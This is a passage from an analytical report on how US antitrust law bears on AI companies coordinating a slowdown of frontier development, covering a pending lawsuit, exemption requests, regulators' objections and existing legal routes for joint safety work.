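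Both sides could use some of the companies' statements. Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The companies can cite this as evidence that they were waiting for permission, and the law generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for a change. But Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence". The plaintiffs can cite this as evidence that the companies meant to go ahead without permission, although the work he had in mind may have been safety checks rather than a speed limit.

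The plaintiffs will also find it hard to show a loss. They sued within a week of the alleged agreement, and the companies kept releasing models through the autumn. To calculate damages, a court would have to estimate how good the models would have been without a slowdown. A claim for an order ending the agreement would be easier to support than one for damages, because a court can order companies to end an illegal agreement before it has caused a loss.

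By early December the suit was less than three months old. Federal antitrust cases of this size usually take years, and the parties often spend much of the first year arguing over whether the complaint is good enough to proceed. Meanwhile, even a weak suit can discourage cooperation, because company lawyers have to consider how each meeting with a rival would look to a jury.

### The request for an exemption

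The argument over an exemption began before the lawsuit. Felstead (2025) warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny could deter AI companies from testing models together, sharing information and pooling resources, even when this was clearly beneficial. After Anthropic had raised the possibility of a coordinated pause, Felstead (2026) considered that harder case in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* and argued that antitrust law might prevent it. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in 2026.

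Amodei asked for a waiver covering certain conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for much more, a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. A waiver for conversations would let the companies compare test results and discuss standards, but it would not necessarily protect a promise to delay a model.

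The administration's "moat" is a barrier that keeps competitors out. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law along with the Justice Department. He made the same accusation on 15 September, though he said he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes him as saying that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge".

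President Trump objected for nearly the opposite reason, questioning, Huamani reports, why AI leaders wanted regulation that, if strongly implemented, would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Rules that ruined the leading companies could not easily protect them as well. Senator Josh Hawley, who has supported making AI developers easier to sue, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

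The best argument for a statutory exemption is that, under the engineers' case, judges may refuse to count a lower risk of catastrophe as a benefit, and only Congress can change that. An exemption would also stop private suits such as *Buist*, which regulators cannot do.

Supporters of agency guidance think a smaller change would be enough. An article in Lawfare suggests that the Justice Department and the FTC could reinstate the general guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, and update them to say that the agencies will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The agencies have issued narrower guidance before, saying in 2014 that companies could generally share information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law.

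Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. Another worried that if regulators accepted safety as a reason to suppress competition, they would soon have to consider many other social goals. This expert preferred guidance partly because agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not name or number the experts, so the paper is more useful for their arguments than as a measure of expert opinion.

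Other experts in the Chamber's discussion would leave antitrust law as it is. One admitted that fear of lawsuits might discourage some useful cooperation, but thought a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety under existing rules. Another said developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives, and the government should regulate them directly instead of letting them regulate each other.

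These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of cooperation. Guidance is probably enough for shared tests and warnings about dangerous behaviour, since these don't restrict any firm's products. A joint limit on the speed of development needs more than guidance, because agencies can promise not to sue but cannot bind private plaintiffs or overrule the Supreme Court.

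### Whether pacing protects incumbents

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao go further than Ferguson and call the request for an exemption "a ruse" (Hanley and Rao, 2026). Whether a rule protects the leading companies depends on what it restricts.

Fixed costs burden small companies most. If every developer has to pay 1 for a safety audit, the cost is 1% of revenue for a company that earns 100 and 50% for one that earns 2. A limit on the capabilities of new models, by contrast, may benefit newcomers, because it holds back the leader and gives others time to catch up. A limit on each company's rate of progress would be better for the leaders, since a newcomer could never close the gap.

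Any slowdown can still help incumbents by extending the life of the products they already sell, as in the example of the three developers. It also lets them postpone spending on training. Regulators could reduce this advantage by exempting developers far behind the frontier, giving the limit an end date, and having someone other than the leading companies decide when to extend it.

Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, but companies that would profit from a limit have not necessarily invented the danger. DuPont expected to profit from a ban on CFCs, and CFCs were in fact destroying the ozone layer. A government can test the companies' motives by proposing a limit without the provisions that protect incumbents and seeing whether the companies still support it.

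### Routes under existing law

Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. Miller says several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

Companies can help an independent body write a safety test and then each decide on its own when to release models that pass it. The steel-pipe case shows that the body needs experts whom the companies cannot outvote. A federal law also limits what registered standards bodies and joint research ventures can owe to actual damages instead of triple damages. It does not cover a research venture's agreement to restrict its members' other research, so it would not protect an agreed slowdown.

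**Review letters.** A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would challenge it. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. Answers can take months, although both agencies promised to reply within a week to some requests during the COVID-19 pandemic. A favourable letter would have reassured the defendants in *Buist*, but it would not have prevented the suit.

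**Agreements sponsored by the President.** The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President arrange voluntary agreements between companies for national defence. Companies that follow the required procedures have a defence against antitrust claims. The government used the Act in the pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. Using it to slow a technology down would be much more unusual, and a president who dislikes limits on AI is unlikely to do so.

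If a statute limits how fast developers may proceed, a company that obeys it has not made an agreement with its rivals. Companies may also lobby together for such a law, as DuPont and other producers did over CFCs.

Informal approval from officials gives much less protection. In a 1940 case, oil companies that had jointly bought up surplus petrol to raise prices argued that government officials had known about the scheme and approved it. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorised the scheme. Companies that added a speed limit to the White House Accord therefore could not rely on the President's support alone.

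Antitrust law also makes it risky for companies to watch each other closely. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, seeing a rival's progress can help firms keep pacing, but courts can treat an exchange of confidential development plans as evidence of a cartel. An outside evaluator could reduce this risk by keeping each company's plans secret and publishing only whether the company had met the standard.

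An American exemption would not bind other countries. All the large American developers sell in Europe, where the Commission has fined companies for agreeing to limit technical development, so a joint slowdown might need approval there too.

### Suits for slowing down and for failing to slow down

All four defendants in *Buist* are also defendants in the suit of 12 November, in which non-profit groups are asking a court to stop them from developing more capable models. The table compares the legal risks of a company's main choices.

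| What the company does | Risk of an antitrust suit | Risk of a suit for moving too fast |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps racing | Low | High |
| Slows down alone | Low | Lower |
| Agrees privately with rivals to slow down | High | Lower |
| Joins rivals in asking for a legal limit | Low | High until the limit takes effect |
| Obeys a limit set by a statute or a court | Low | Lower |

The two suits do not conflict in law, because *Buist* challenges an agreement between competitors, while the non-profit groups challenge each company's own conduct. A company can satisfy both by slowing down on its own. A court order that stopped all five defendants in the November suit would not be an agreement between them either. A settlement would need more care, because if the five companies negotiated a common limit on their pace, subscribers could describe it as the kind of deal that *Buist* alleges.

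A company that slows down alone may lose customers and investors, and in Gan's model slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a shared rule would.

Antitrust law could weaken a negligence claim against a company that keeps racing. Suppose a delay would prevent 25 of expected harm, and would cost the company 6 if its rivals delayed too but 60 if it delayed alone. Under the Hand test, refusing to delay is negligent if the delay costs less than the harm it would prevent, so the company is negligent at a cost of 6 but not at 60. If the law forbids a joint delay, the company can argue that it could only have delayed alone, at a cost of 60. A court might reject this argument, since most of the 60 is business lost to competitors rather than a cost to society. A government limit would avoid the dispute, because every company could then delay at a cost of 6.
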